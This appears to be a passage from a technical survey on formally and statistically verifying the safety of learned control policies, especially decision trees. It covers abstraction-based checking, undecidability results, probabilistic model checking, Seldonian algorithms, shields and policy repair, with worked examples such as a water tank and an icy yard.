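Suppose the tank's threshold is 0.6, the level starts between 0.25 and 0.30, and it must never fall below 0.15. The conditions "x < 0.15" and "x ≤ 0.6" divide the levels into three groups:

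| Group | Levels | Groups it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Low | below 0.15 | the policy must never get here |
| Middle | 0.15 to 0.6 | middle, high |
| High | above 0.6 | low, middle |

The checker draws an arrow from one group to another if at least one state in the first leads to a state in the second. It then looks for a path from the start group to a forbidden one. If no such path exists, the policy is safe for an unlimited number of steps. In this example, a path goes from middle to high to low.

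No real run follows this path. The arrow from high to low exists because 0.62 leads to 0.12, but the tank never reaches 0.62 from its start levels. The checker adds a condition, such as "x < 0.65", to separate the levels that cause the problem from the rest of the high group. A path still remains because 0.32, in the middle group, leads to 0.62, so the checker splits that group too. It continues until no path is left or it finds one that a real run can follow. For the tank, this takes several more rounds and ends with a proof.

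The full calculation requires many small checks. For each pair of groups and each action, the program checks whether the first group contains a state where the policy chooses that action and the action leads to the second group. Jain and colleagues run these checks with Veritas, which in their comparison was much faster than general solvers such as Z3, which Bastani and colleagues used.

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) introduced Veritas, a tool that calculates upper and lower bounds on an ensemble's output and improves them as it runs. For a policy, the relevant output is one action's total minus the highest total among the other actions. If the upper bound on this difference is negative, the policy never chooses that action in that group, and the program can leave out the arrow. Veritas was built to examine one input at a time, but an arrow connects a state with its successor,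 so Jain and colleagues add a second copy of the state variables as extra inputs. The additional trees described earlier link the two copies.

The researchers tested the method on planning tasks such as stacking blocks and transporting packages, and on a storage problem based on a logistics operation at Airbus. Aircraft parts arrive in a different order from the one the factory needs, so a policy has to store some of them on racks. A state is unsafe if every rack is full. In all tasks, they trained tree ensembles to imitate neural networks and then verified both kinds of policy.

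The ensembles usually performed about as well as their teachers, except in the Airbus task, where good ensembles were sometimes hard to train. They were almost always faster to verify, often by orders of magnitude. In several cases the program verified an ensemble, sometimes within seconds, but had not finished verifying the network after 12 hours.

The method also has an advantage over ordinary predicate abstraction, which maps everything that could happen under any policy. Jain and colleagues map only the transitions that result from actions the policy chooses. Ordinary predicate abstraction, as implemented in the widely used model checker nuXmv, ran out of memory on every problem. Some of nuXmv's other methods were competitive, though, and beat the new method on several tasks.

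Jain and colleagues also checked whether a small robot with distance sensors ever hits a wall that is several steps away at the start. Earlier work had checked whether the robot would drive into a wall directly in front of it. When the teacher was a network that earlier researchers had found safe in this one-step check, the verification time didn't increase with the distance to the wall.

With another network, the check found that the robot could hit the wall, but the ensembles trained to imitate this network were safe because they happened to turn the robot away at the last step. Nothing in their training encouraged this.

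Jain and colleagues call their constraint reach-avoid, but unlike the definition in the first section, theirs counts a policy as unsafe only if it can enter an unsafe state before reaching the goal. A policy that drives in circles forever without entering an unsafe state therefore passes. They measured how often the policies for the planning tasks reach the goal, but only by simulation. The method of Schilling and colleagues proves that every run reaches the goal within the time limit.

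### How hard is the problem in general?

Bastani and colleagues chose decision trees partly because their structure makes them easy to verify, and the previous section showed that this is true for single decisions. But for whole runs with no time limit, Schilling and colleagues prove that no algorithm can give the right answer for every tree, even when the physics is as simple as in the tank, where each action adds fixed amounts to the state.

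Their proof shows that a tree can imitate a computer. Take a machine with two counters, a and b, that both start at 0, and this program:

1. Add 1 to a.
2. If b is 0, go to line 1.
3. Stop.

A decision tree can run the program if its state consists of a, b and the number of the current line:

```
if line <= 1:       add 1 to a, add 1 to line
else if line <= 2:
    if b <= 0:      subtract 1 from line
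    else:           add 1 to line
else:               subtract 3 from line
```

The goal is line 0, which the tree can reach only from "stop". This program never reaches line 0, because b stays at 0 and the program returns to line 1 each time. Longer programs of this kind can carry out any calculation that a computer can. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop. An algorithm that could verify every tree would be able to do that, so it can't exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

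For a closely related kind of rule, the piecewise affine map, the problem is undecidable with even fewer variables. Such a map divides the states into regions and applies a separate formula in each, such as 0.5x + 0.2. With two variables, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a run from one state ever reaches another. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists for maps with one variable and two regions. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023) calls this question one of the most basic open problems in its field, and *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) still lists it as open.

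The tank policy is a map of this kind, but it is easy to check because it only adds or subtracts constants. From a start level of 0.3, every later level is a multiple of 0.1. There are only eleven such levels between 0 and 1, so the run must either leave the range or repeat itself. This argument would no longer work if the policy could also multiply the level by a number.

A time limit makes the problem decidable, but Schilling and colleagues prove that it is then PSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve it with an amount of memory that is polynomial in the size of the input, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem with this property, including 3-SAT, the logic puzzle from the previous section. Most computer scientists expect PSPACE-complete problems to need exponential time.

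The theorem depends on time limits that are short to write down but long to simulate. A limit of 10²⁰ steps has only 21 digits, but at a billion steps per second a simulation would take more than 3,000 years. Real tasks rarely need limits that long. An engineer can check 500 steps from a single start state by running the policy. *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (2016) shows that checking whether one state leads to another within a time limit takes only polynomial time for piecewise affine maps. In practice, the difficulty is covering infinitely many start states at once, because the set of possible states can split again at every step.

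In theory, trees therefore have no general advantage over neural networks for verifying whole runs. Schilling and colleagues note that systems controlled by neural networks can also imitate any computer, and these systems face the same limits. The evidence that trees are easier to verify comes from experiments such as those with the quadrotor and the tree ensembles. These experiments cover a few tasks chosen by researchers developing methods for trees.

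A small tree can also be hard to verify. Schilling and colleagues found that the effort depends mainly on how often the set of possible states falls on both sides of a threshold. The nine-node tree for the acrobot took at least seven times as long to verify as the nine-node tree for the mountain car. Their method failed to verify the cart-pole policy when the pole started out hanging down.

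## How are constraints checked when the environment is random or unknown?

The proofs in the previous section assume that an action always has the same result in the same state. But a delivery robot in an icy yard can take the same step twice and fall only once. The auditor then has to work out how likely a failure is. The method depends on whether the auditor knows the probability of each result, has a simulator, or has only records of past decisions.

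### Known probabilities

Once an engineer fixes the policy π, an MDP has no choices left, only chance. What remains is the induced Markov chain, a set of states with a probability of moving from each state s to each next state s′:

P^π(s′ | s) = P(s′ | s, π(s))

In the simplest example, a robot has two states, "upright" and "fallen". If it has a 1% chance of falling at every step, the chance that it is still upright after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so it falls in 63% of runs. To reduce this to 1%, the risk per step would have to be about 0.01%. *Statistical limits and conditional complexity in real-world reinforcement learning* gives a more general bound. If the chance of staying safe is at least α at every step, the chance of staying safe for T steps is at least αᵀ.

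Usually the risk depends on the state. Suppose the robot walks fast on dry ground and slowly on ice, with these probabilities for the next step:

| Current state and action | Dry | Ice | Fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, walk fast | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Ice, walk slowly | 50% | 48% | 2% |

Let pₕ(s) be the probability that the robot falls within h steps from state s. It is 1 if the robot has already fallen and 0 if it is upright and no steps are left. In all other cases,

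pₕ(s) = Σ P^π(s′ | s) · pₕ₋₁(s′), summed over all next states s′.

With one step left, the risk is 0 on dry ground and 2% on ice. With two steps left, it is 0.1 · 2% = 0.2% on dry ground and 0.48 · 2% + 2% = 2.96% on ice. Repeating the calculation up to 100 steps gives a risk of 27% for a robot that starts on dry ground. If the robot also walked fast on ice, and this raised its chance of falling there from 2% to 10% and lowered its chance of staying on ice to 40%, the risk would be 77%.

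*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same recursion, but assumes that the system takes the least risky action at every later step. The resulting probabilities therefore measure how dangerous a state is under the safest possible policy, and the danger can be much greater under the policy an auditor is checking. The paper uses these probabilities to build shields, which block actions that are too risky.

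Programs that do such calculations are called probabilistic model checkers. PRISM and Storm are widely used examples. A probabilistic model checker calculated the success probabilities of the taxi networks described earlier.

Model checkers can also calculate averages, so they can measure how much performance is lost by making a policy easier to read. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) describes a maze in which a robot slips into an unintended neighbouring cell 10% of the time. The best policy needs 12.8 steps on average, and any tree that expresses it has at least four levels. The best tree with two levels needs 13.3 steps, half a step more.

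The main limit is the number of states, because the program has to calculate a value for each of them. Andriushchenko and colleagues worked with a model of 1.5 million states and cut a tree from 236 tests to 22 while losing less than 1% of the performance. But dividing each of the four cart-pole variables into 100 levels already gives 100 million states, and two more variables would make it a trillion. The result would also apply only to the rounded version of the system.

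Some constraints further increase the number of states. In an example from Manganaris and colleagues, a robot has to keep visiting two offices. Its position alone doesn't show which office it has to visit next, so the checker must record this too. The record has three possible values, which can triple the number of states. Marzari and colleagues warn that complicated constraints can make the number of states grow exponentially.

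Fixing the policy can shrink the problem, because the checker has to examine only the states that the policy can reach. In the slippery maze it has to examine every cell anyway, since the robot can eventually slip into any of them.

The probabilities also have to be right. If the risk per step in the first example is 1.5% rather than 1%, the risk over 100 steps is 78%.

### A simulator but no probabilities

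Often nobody can write down the probabilities, but a simulator can produce as many runs as an engineer wants. Statistical model checking uses such runs to calculate a limit on the failure rate. If a policy fails in a share p of all runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.1%, this chance drops to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

If 2,995 runs produce no failure, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The number of runs needed is roughly three divided by the maximum allowed failure rate, so a limit of one failure in a billion runs would take about three billion runs. This number doesn't depend on how many states the system has, so a robot with 400 variables needs no more runs than one with four.

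The 95% describes the reliability of the test, since a policy with a failure rate of 0.1% or more passes it at most 5% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) similarly describes "this policy is safe" as a statement about our belief given the data rather than about the policy itself.

The calculation relies on assumptions that are easy to break. The simulator has to produce start states and disturbances as often as they occur in real use, so 2,995 runs on dry ground are no evidence about ice. The runs must also be independent. Steps within a run depend on one another, so 30 runs of 100 steps don't count as 3,000 trials. The limit applies to the chance of failure in a single run, and the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of runs. A robot that fails in 0.1% of its deliveries has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 deliveries.

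The engineer also must not keep testing new policies until one passes. If 20 policies each have a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

This last problem affects the method for training policies that Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) present in *SMC-ES*. They search for a neural network that works in a set of sample situations, then test it in new random ones. If it fails, they add the situations where it failed to the set and search again. When a network passes, they state with 99% confidence that it breaks the constraint, or earns less than a promised reward, in at most 1% of runs.

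But the 99% guarantee holds for each test separately, and the correctness proof applies it to the whole loop. If ten networks that should fail are tested in turn, the chance that at least one passes is up to 10%. Dividing the permitted 1% error among the tests would fix this.

Their results do show that ordinary training rarely meets even this standard. They tested 25 published neural policies for four simulated robots, checking only whether the robot ever entered an unsafe state, such as falling over. Six passed, but none of the four policies for the humanoid robot did. Getting their own humanoid policy to pass took about 10,900 processor hours. They write that it "never falls regardless of its initial state", but their certificate allows it to fall in one run out of a hundred.

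Sampling differs from a proof mainly in that a proof covers every start state in the model, while a sampled failure rate is an average over start states. If a robot always falls when carrying an unusual type of parcel that makes up 0.01% of deliveries, it will probably pass the 2,995-run test, even though it will fall on every delivery for a customer who sends only such parcels.

### Logged data only

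A hospital can't try out thousands of random treatment policies on patients, and it may not have a reliable simulator either. It does have records of what doctors did and what happened next. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) introduced Seldonian algorithms, which can work with such records. The name comes from a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm a takes data D and returns a rule a(D), and it must satisfy

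P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where g is positive if the rule behaves in a way the user wants to prevent, and δ is the permitted probability of returning such a rule. The user chooses both. A typical algorithm of this kind works in three steps, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies to training with human feedback:

1. Split the data into two parts.
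2. Use the first part to choose a promising candidate.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper limit on g that holds with probability 1 − δ. If the limit is at most 0, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

As with the 20 policies above, the split matters because the best score among many candidates is often partly luck, and that luck does not carry over to fresh data.

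Suppose at most 5% of a rule's decisions may be harmful, δ is 5%, and the candidate makes 30 harmful decisions in 1,000 held-out cases. The observed rate is 3%, but the true rate could be higher. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of harm between 0 and 1, adds a margin of √(ln 20 / 2,000), or 3.9 percentage points. The upper limit is 6.9%, so the algorithm returns "no solution found". With 4,000 cases and the same observed rate, the limit is 4.9% and the candidate passes. "No solution found" can therefore mean that no safe rule exists or that there isn't enough data.

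A calculation based on Student's t-test adds only 0.9 points, so the candidate would pass with the first 1,000 cases. But this test assumes the average is normally distributed, which is only approximately true. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* calls algorithms that rely on such false but reasonable assumptions "semi-safe".

Checking a new policy is also harder because the records show what happened under the old one. Suppose a clinic's old policy randomly chose a low insulin dose on 80% of days and a high dose on 20%, and the new policy would always choose the high dose. Of 1,000 recorded days, 200 have the high dose, and the patient's blood sugar fell too low on 6 of these. The algorithm gives each high-dose day a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and ignores the others, so it estimates that blood sugar would fall too low on 5 · 6 / 1,000 = 3% of days under the new policy. Because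 one day can now count five times, Hoeffding's margin is also five times as large, about 19 percentage points.

The weights multiply over a sequence of decisions. Only one in 3,125 runs of the old policy contains five high doses in a row, so 1,000 recorded runs will probably include none. If the old policy was a decision tree that always gave the low dose, the records contain no information about the high dose. A readable policy that returns a single action per state is easy to trace, but its records are a poor basis for testing a successor.

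In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the work, Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy sets how much insulin a person injects before a meal, and a new policy must not make low blood sugar more common than the old one did. A standard algorithm often returned policies that made it more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with three to six months of data. By the formula above, 200 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%.

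*SNPL* (2025), a later method, instead returns the existing policy when no candidate passes. Its constraints apply to changes from the existing policy, so this fallback is safe only in the sense that it makes nothing worse. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policy it returns but can't regulate one that somebody else trained. An auditor could still run the safety test on such a policy if nobody had used the test data to train it, but could only accept or reject the policy.

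### Group fairness

A limit on the difference between two groups is also a constraint on probabilities. Suppose the bank from earlier now approves everyone who earns more than $3,000 a month. Changing only an applicant's sex never changes the decision, so the tree passes the pairwise check. The group constraint might be

| P(approve | woman) − P(approve | man) | ≤ 0.05.

If 57% of the women who apply and 60% of the men earn more than $3,000, the difference is 3 percentage points and the tree passes this check too.

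The calculation needs a model of the applicants, just as the robot example needed a model of the yard. FairSquare (Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2017) takes the decision rule and a description of the population, both written as programs, and calculates bounds on the probabilities until they show whether the rule meets the constraint. VeriFair (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) draws random applicants from such a description until it has enough to decide. It can handle much larger models than FairSquare, but its answer has a small chance of being wrong.

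The bank needs a sample of about 4,100 women and 4,100 men to estimate the difference in approval rates to within 3 points with 95% confidence, using Hoeffding's inequality. It could then claim to meet the 5-point limit if it observed a difference of at most 2 points.

A Seldonian algorithm can enforce a group constraint while training on real records. Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods, including a neural network, predicted grades that were too high on average for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of approximately 95%. The probability is approximate because these versions used the t-test.

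None of these results holds after a large change in the population. If the bank opens a branch in a town where 60% of male applicants but only 45% of female applicants earn more than $3,000, the difference there is 15 points, even though the tree is the same. The pairwise check still holds because it covers every possible applicant.

Small changes are easier to handle. If at most a share η of each group changes, each group's approval rate moves by at most η, and the difference between two groups' rates moves by at most 2η. If a tree's approval rates differ by 3 percentage points and the limit is 5, the tree is therefore certain to pass only if no more than 1% of each group changes. Anyone who expects more change than that has to repeat the check with new data.

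### Are probabilistic guarantees enough?

König and colleagues argue that systems whose failure would be dangerous need a formal proof, and that no probabilistic guarantee is sufficient for them. One of their cart-pole trees supports this view. It broke the constraint in 12 of 100 million runs from random start states. This tree would pass the 2,995-run test more than 99.9% of the time, and an engineer would need about 25 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a single failure. A fleet of machines with this failure rate, making ten million runs a day, would have at least one failure on most days.

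Thomas and colleagues write that it is generally impossible to guarantee that a learned system will never misbehave, so the best an algorithm can do is make this unlikely. Curcio and colleagues state that for general nonlinear systems with continuous uncertainty, no algorithm can always decide whether a safe policy exists. König and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs require known dynamics and cover a limited number of steps.

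Part of the disagreement arises because "probabilistic" describes two kinds of claim. PRISM or Storm can prove that the robot on the icy yard falls in 27% of runs, and within the model this is as certain as any other proof. A failure rate estimated by sampling can be wrong even if the simulator is perfect, because the sample may contain too few failures by chance. The objection of König and colleagues has much more force against sampled rates. It has little force against proved probabilities, because a robot that keeps crossing ice will eventually fall under either of the policies above, so a probability is the most that anyone can prove.

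An engineer can sometimes avoid probabilities by proving safety for every disturbance up to a limit, such as every wind below 15 metres per second. But someone still has to find out how often the wind exceeds that limit, which requires data.

Demanding a proof is reasonable for cart-pole because the equations are known, and sampling is a poor substitute. But nobody has exact equations for a patient's metabolism, so neither a learned insulin-dosing policy nor the current treatment can be proven never to cause low blood sugar. A hospital that rejected every probabilistic guarantee would have no grounds for keeping the current treatment or for replacing it.

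## What can be done when the check fails?

In toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues used one counterexample to find a single bad region of the tree, which they repaired by hand. Few failures are that easy to locate. An engineer can also use a program to repair the policy, block its dangerous actions while the system runs, or build a new policy from rules that already have a proof.

### Retraining from the states that failed

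VESPA, the method of König and colleagues, uses a failed proof as training material. It starts with a finished decision tree and repeats four steps:

1. Follow the set of possible states step by step until part of it breaks the constraint.
2. Take that part and undo the recorded actions one by one, which leads back to earlier states where a different action might still have helped.
3. Retrain the tree, with half of the training runs starting in these earlier states and half in the usual start states.
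4. Verify the new tree, and return to the old one if the proof has got worse.

In the water tank example, the policy with the faulty threshold of 0.8 adds 0.3 up to that level and subtracts 0.5 above it. If the level starts between 0 and 0.05, it is between 1.0 and 1.05 after six steps, so part of the set has overflowed. Undoing the last two additions gives levels between 0.4 and 0.45. Training runs that start in an overflowing tank provide no useful signal, but runs that start at these earlier levels overflow after two steps unless the policy changes, which gives a strong signal to lower the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the tank never overflows.

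For cart-pole, VESPA goes back ten steps. In MountainCarContinuous, the other test task, the car must reach the goal within 200 steps. VESPA goes back to the start for this task because the first few pushes largely decide whether the car gains enough speed.

The two tasks also use different shapes for the sets of states. Boxes suit cart-pole because the tree's tests cut them exactly into smaller boxes, but the program has to over-approximate how each box moves. For the mountain car, VESPA uses zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat sides that can be tilted. A tilted square is a zonotope, so the turning square from earlier would keep its true size. However, a test usually cuts a zonotope into pieces that are not zonotopes, so the program has to enclose each piece in a larger zonotope.

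To measure what the counterexamples contribute, König and colleagues ran the same loop with all training runs starting in the usual start states:

| | Before repair | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: average number of steps proved | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: average return (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain car: runs that end with a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
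| Mountain car: average return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On cart-pole, the counterexamples mainly saved time. The loop got as far in two rounds with them as it did in ten without them. The checker did not complete a proof for all 200 steps for any tree, and it ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples, so the averages are lower limits.

The repair also lowered the return. König and colleagues suspect this happened because the new training runs stopped by step 200, while the return covers up to 500 steps. But the version without counterexamples had the same limit and lost much less return, so the focus on failing states probably contributed.

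On the mountain car task, retraining and checking again was usually enough, even without counterexamples. The 60 runs also started from only six different trees, so a lead of seven runs is weak evidence that the counterexamples helped. The proofs are strong because they cover every start position the task allows.

### When does "not verified" mean "unsafe"?

None of the six cart-pole policies with near-maximal return passed verification for 200 steps. Two of them broke the constraint in simulation, so they are unsafe. The other four have not been shown to be either safe or unsafe.

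How often the checker raises a false alarm depends on the task. For the mountain car, König and colleagues divided the start positions into small regions and simulated 1,024 runs from each. Of the regions without a proof, 98.6% contained a run that missed the goal, so an "unsafe" verdict was nearly always right.

The cart-pole verdicts are less reliable. In a single step, the excess growth of a box is typically at most 0.02% of its width. But if a box extends even slightly into a neighbouring leaf, the checker has to follow an extra piece with a different action, and these pieces add up over many steps.

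For 18 cart-pole trees, the researchers took the start states that led to the first alarm and split them into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, every small box got safely past the step where the alarm occurred. Those alarms were false, although the trees may still fail later.

König and colleagues argue that false counterexamples must be rare or harmless, because training on the counterexamples worked. The split boxes suggest that false counterexamples are common but harmless on cart-pole. Because of the split boxes, part of the rise from 63.8 to 92.7 steps may also reflect trees that are easier for the checker to follow rather than safer.

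### Patching single regions

Retraining can remove one failure and cause another, because moving one threshold changes the action in many states. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, which changes the policy only where the proof requires it. The policies it repairs are neural networks built from small lookup tables. These networks round their inputs, so they divide the states into boxes with one action each, like a decision tree with an enormous number of leaves.

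ReachECO also follows sets of states forward. When a set is about to lead to a violation, ReachECO searches for another action that avoids it. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches for two safe actions in a row, then goes back another step and searches for three, and so on. For example, a car that is 5 m from a wall at 20 m/s will crash whatever it does, so the repair has to change an earlier action.

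Two failures may require different actions in the same box, so a solver looks for one choice of actions that resolves all the failures found so far and stays close to the original policy. ReachECO then resumes verification from the earliest step that the change affects.

Kresse and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends and that every policy it returns as repaired is safe for the number of steps covered. If it tries every possible action and the solver has enough time, it also finds a repair whenever one exists that its checker can verify. VESPA has no such guarantee, since a round of retraining may fail to produce a better tree.

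In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five policies with proofs that hold for unlimited time, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When the researchers gave it the states that make a crash unavoidable in advance, ReachECO took about 2 seconds and changed the action in 8% of the boxes. Without this information, and with full braking as the only new action it could try, it took 19 seconds and changed 13%. Repair by retraining took 25 seconds and changed 97%.

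In another task, a car had no accident in 1,000 simulated runs, yet the proof failed after three steps. Changing 39 boxes was enough to complete the proof. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the changes had removed rare accidents or false alarms. This hardly matters to someone who needs a safe car, because the repaired policy has a proof either way.

A docking task required patches to 3,309 boxes. That was less than 0.001% of the total, but a decision tree with that many added exceptions would be unreadable. VESPA instead adjusts the tests and actions of a tree with at most 128 leaves, so the tree stays the same size. Both methods need a model of the motion, and Kresse and colleagues had to work out suitable over-approximations for each task. Neither method has been shown to work on systems with many variables.

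### Blocking actions while the system runs

A shield leaves the policy as it is and blocks any action that carries too much risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, developed a version for systems with random outcomes. It requires an MDP, but only of the part of the task that matters for safety. In the version that Rieder and colleagues use, a program calculates the risk of breaking the constraint within h steps for every state s and action a:

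risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min risk(s′, a′, h − 1), summed over all next states s′, with the minimum over all actions a′

The risk is 1 in states that already break the constraint, and 0 in all others when no steps are left. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most ε, a threshold the user chooses.

Suppose the robot in the icy yard has a shield with h = 5 and ε = 5%. On ice, the risk is 4.3% for walking slowly and 12.0% for walking fast, so the shield blocks walking fast. If ε were 4%, both actions would be too risky. Rieder and colleagues call such a state dangerous, and their shield then allows only the least risky action.

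A shield can improve performance as well as safety. Jansen and colleagues found that learning took far fewer runs with a shield in experiments with the video game Pac-Man and service robots. Rieder and colleagues trained a system to cross a frozen lake. It learned to reach the goal with a shield, but without one it stayed near its starting point, apparently because it could not explore the area around the holes.

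If ε is 0 and the calculation has no time limit, the shield guarantees that the system never breaks the constraint in the model, as long as it starts in a state where this is possible. The shield also never blocks a policy that is already safe. With a positive ε, the guarantee is much weaker than it seems. The robot that walks slowly on ice never exceeds the 5% limit, but it still falls in 27% of 100-step runs, as calculated earlier.

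A longer horizon doesn't fully solve this, because the formula assumes the system takes the safest action at every later step. Suppose a robot passes two optional shortcuts, each with a 4% risk of falling, and the rest of the route is safe. Each shortcut meets the 5% limit, but a robot that takes both falls in 7.8% of runs.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield cannot, in general, keep the total risk within a limit and still allow every safe policy. Suppose a robot starts at depot A or depot B with equal probability, and each depot has a safe road and a shortcut on which the robot falls 10% of the time. The total risk must not exceed 5%. A policy that takes the shortcut at only one depot has a risk of 5%, which meets the limit, but a policy that takes it at both has a risk of 10%. When the robot is at one depot, the shield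 has no information about what the policy would do at the other. If it allows both shortcuts, it allows an unsafe policy, and if it blocks either one, it interferes with a safe policy.

Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that allow some of the safe policies and block others. Their program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then adds choices from recorded runs one at a time, keeping each only if the total risk stays within the limit. If the shortcut at A comes first in the records, the shield allows it and blocks the one at B. In the experiments, these shields allowed much more than other safe shields, but they can require many recorded choices.

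All these calculations need the correct probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield for cases where they are unknown. The shield uses a model that is learned from data and allows for uncertainty about the probabilities. It guarantees safety with high confidence during and after training.

### Explaining a shield

A shield is usually a table that lists the allowed actions for every state. For a simulated car on a three-lane highway, Rieder and colleagues computed a table with 232,216 entries. An entry might allow braking and forbid a lane change, but it doesn't include the reason.

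Turning the table into a decision tree helps less than one might expect. A policy for the car chooses one of five actions, while a shield can allow any of the 31 non-empty combinations of them. The tree needs extra tests to separate states whose allowed actions differ by only one.

Rieder and colleagues therefore divide the explanation into three levels. Suppose the car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and the driver asks why the car may not keep its speed:

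- The level 1 tree classifies the state. The distance is between 3 and 10 m, so the state is critical, which means that the shield allows some actions and blocks others.
- The level 2 tree covers only the states in that leaf. The distance is below 5 m, so the only allowed action is braking.
- The level 3 tree shows what could happen otherwise. If the car keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 after one step, and even braking will then come too late.

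The table gives the number of entries in the shield and the number of nodes in each tree. The level 2 figures are averages because each leaf that needs an explanation has its own level 2 tree.

| Task | Entries in the shield | Single tree | Level 1 tree | Level 2 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
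| Highway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for the three-lane highway, with just under 70 nodes for level 1 and an average of 36 for level 2. Individual trees can also be much larger than the average. With two lanes and variable speed, one level 2 tree has 81 nodes and the others are small.

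Much of the reduction depends on tests that engineers supply, such as a test of how much distance would remain if the car accelerated. Rieder and colleagues write that one more such test would make the largest level 1 tree much smaller, but finding it requires detailed knowledge of the task. They have not yet tested whether people understand the trees.

The trees explain what the shield blocks, but not how the neural network chooses among the allowed actions. The shield also depends on the accuracy of its model. On the three-lane highway, the car crashed a few times during training even though ε was 0, because the model was not completely accurate.

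### Trees from strategies that are already safe

An engineer can also prove safety before making the tree rather than after. Tools such as Uppaal Stratego take a model of the system and compute a strategy, a table of the actions that meet the safety constraint in each state. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that turns such tables into decision trees. The program splits the states until all the states in each leaf have the same allowed actions.

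Unlike a distilled tree, this tree reproduces the strategy's table exactly or keeps only some of the actions it allows. As *dtControl 2.0* (2021) points out, the properties proved for the strategy therefore also hold for the tree, so the tree doesn't need to be verified separately.

Suppose a strategy allows only braking when the car ahead is within 10 m, braking or holding speed from 10 to 20 m, and any action beyond 20 m. A decision tree that represents this strategy exactly needs two tests. If the tree may instead choose one allowed action per state, it needs no tests, because it can always brake. This is safe, but the car never moves. Choosing the fastest allowed action lets the car move, but the tree then needs both tests again.

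When Ashok and colleagues let their program choose among the allowed actions while building the tree, it produced trees with fewer than ten tests in 5 of 10 case studies. Someone who wants a small tree that also performs well has to account for performance in the strategy or in the choice of actions.

The method can't guarantee a readable tree. Rieder and colleagues used dtControl for their shields, and the single tree for the three-lane highway still had 555 nodes. The method also requires a complete strategy for a finite list of states, so a continuous system has to be divided into cells in a way that preserves the proof.

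### A verified program beside a neural network

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, combine a network with a program that is simple enough to verify. Their method, REVEL, uses this policy:

```
if every state the network's action could lead to is in the invariant:
    take the network's action
else:
    take the program's action
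```

The invariant is a set of safe states that the program never leaves. In the water tank example, the threshold of 0.6 keeps the level between 0 and 1. Suppose each new level may be off by up to 0.05. If the network proposes adding 0.35 at a level of 0.6, the new level would be between 0.90 and 1.00, so the policy accepts the proposal. At 0.7, the same proposal could raise the level to 1.10, so the program takes over and subtracts 0.5.

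The combined policy is safe whatever the network proposes, so nobody has to verify the network. This mattered because the best verification tools of the time could not verify any of the researchers' networks within half an hour.

An ordinary shield stays fixed during training, while REVEL improves the program as the network learns. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a network to imitate the current program.
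2. Improve the network with rewards, while the program continues to replace unsafe actions.
3. Fit a new program to the combined policy and prove that it is safe.

The programs divide the states into regions and use a linear formula for the action in each, much like ORCAID's rule sets. Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten control tasks. On seven, it performed about as well as or better than ordinary training without a safety guarantee. On four, it beat a version with a shield that never changed, which suggests that a fixed shield can limit learning. Ordinary training broke the constraint on eight tasks, even though the reward penalised violations.

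Ensuring safety took a lot of computing time. On eight of the ten tasks, an average of 87% of the time went into finding new programs and proving them safe. For one driving task, this took about seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for training the network. Each task also needed a handwritten first safe program and a handwritten worst-case model of the motion, which REVEL can't correct during training.

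The result is only partly readable. A person can tell from the program and the invariant which states the system will stay in, but not what it will do there, because the network chooses the action whenever its proposal passes the test. An engineer who needs to read every decision could use the last verified program alone but would give up whatever performance the network adds.

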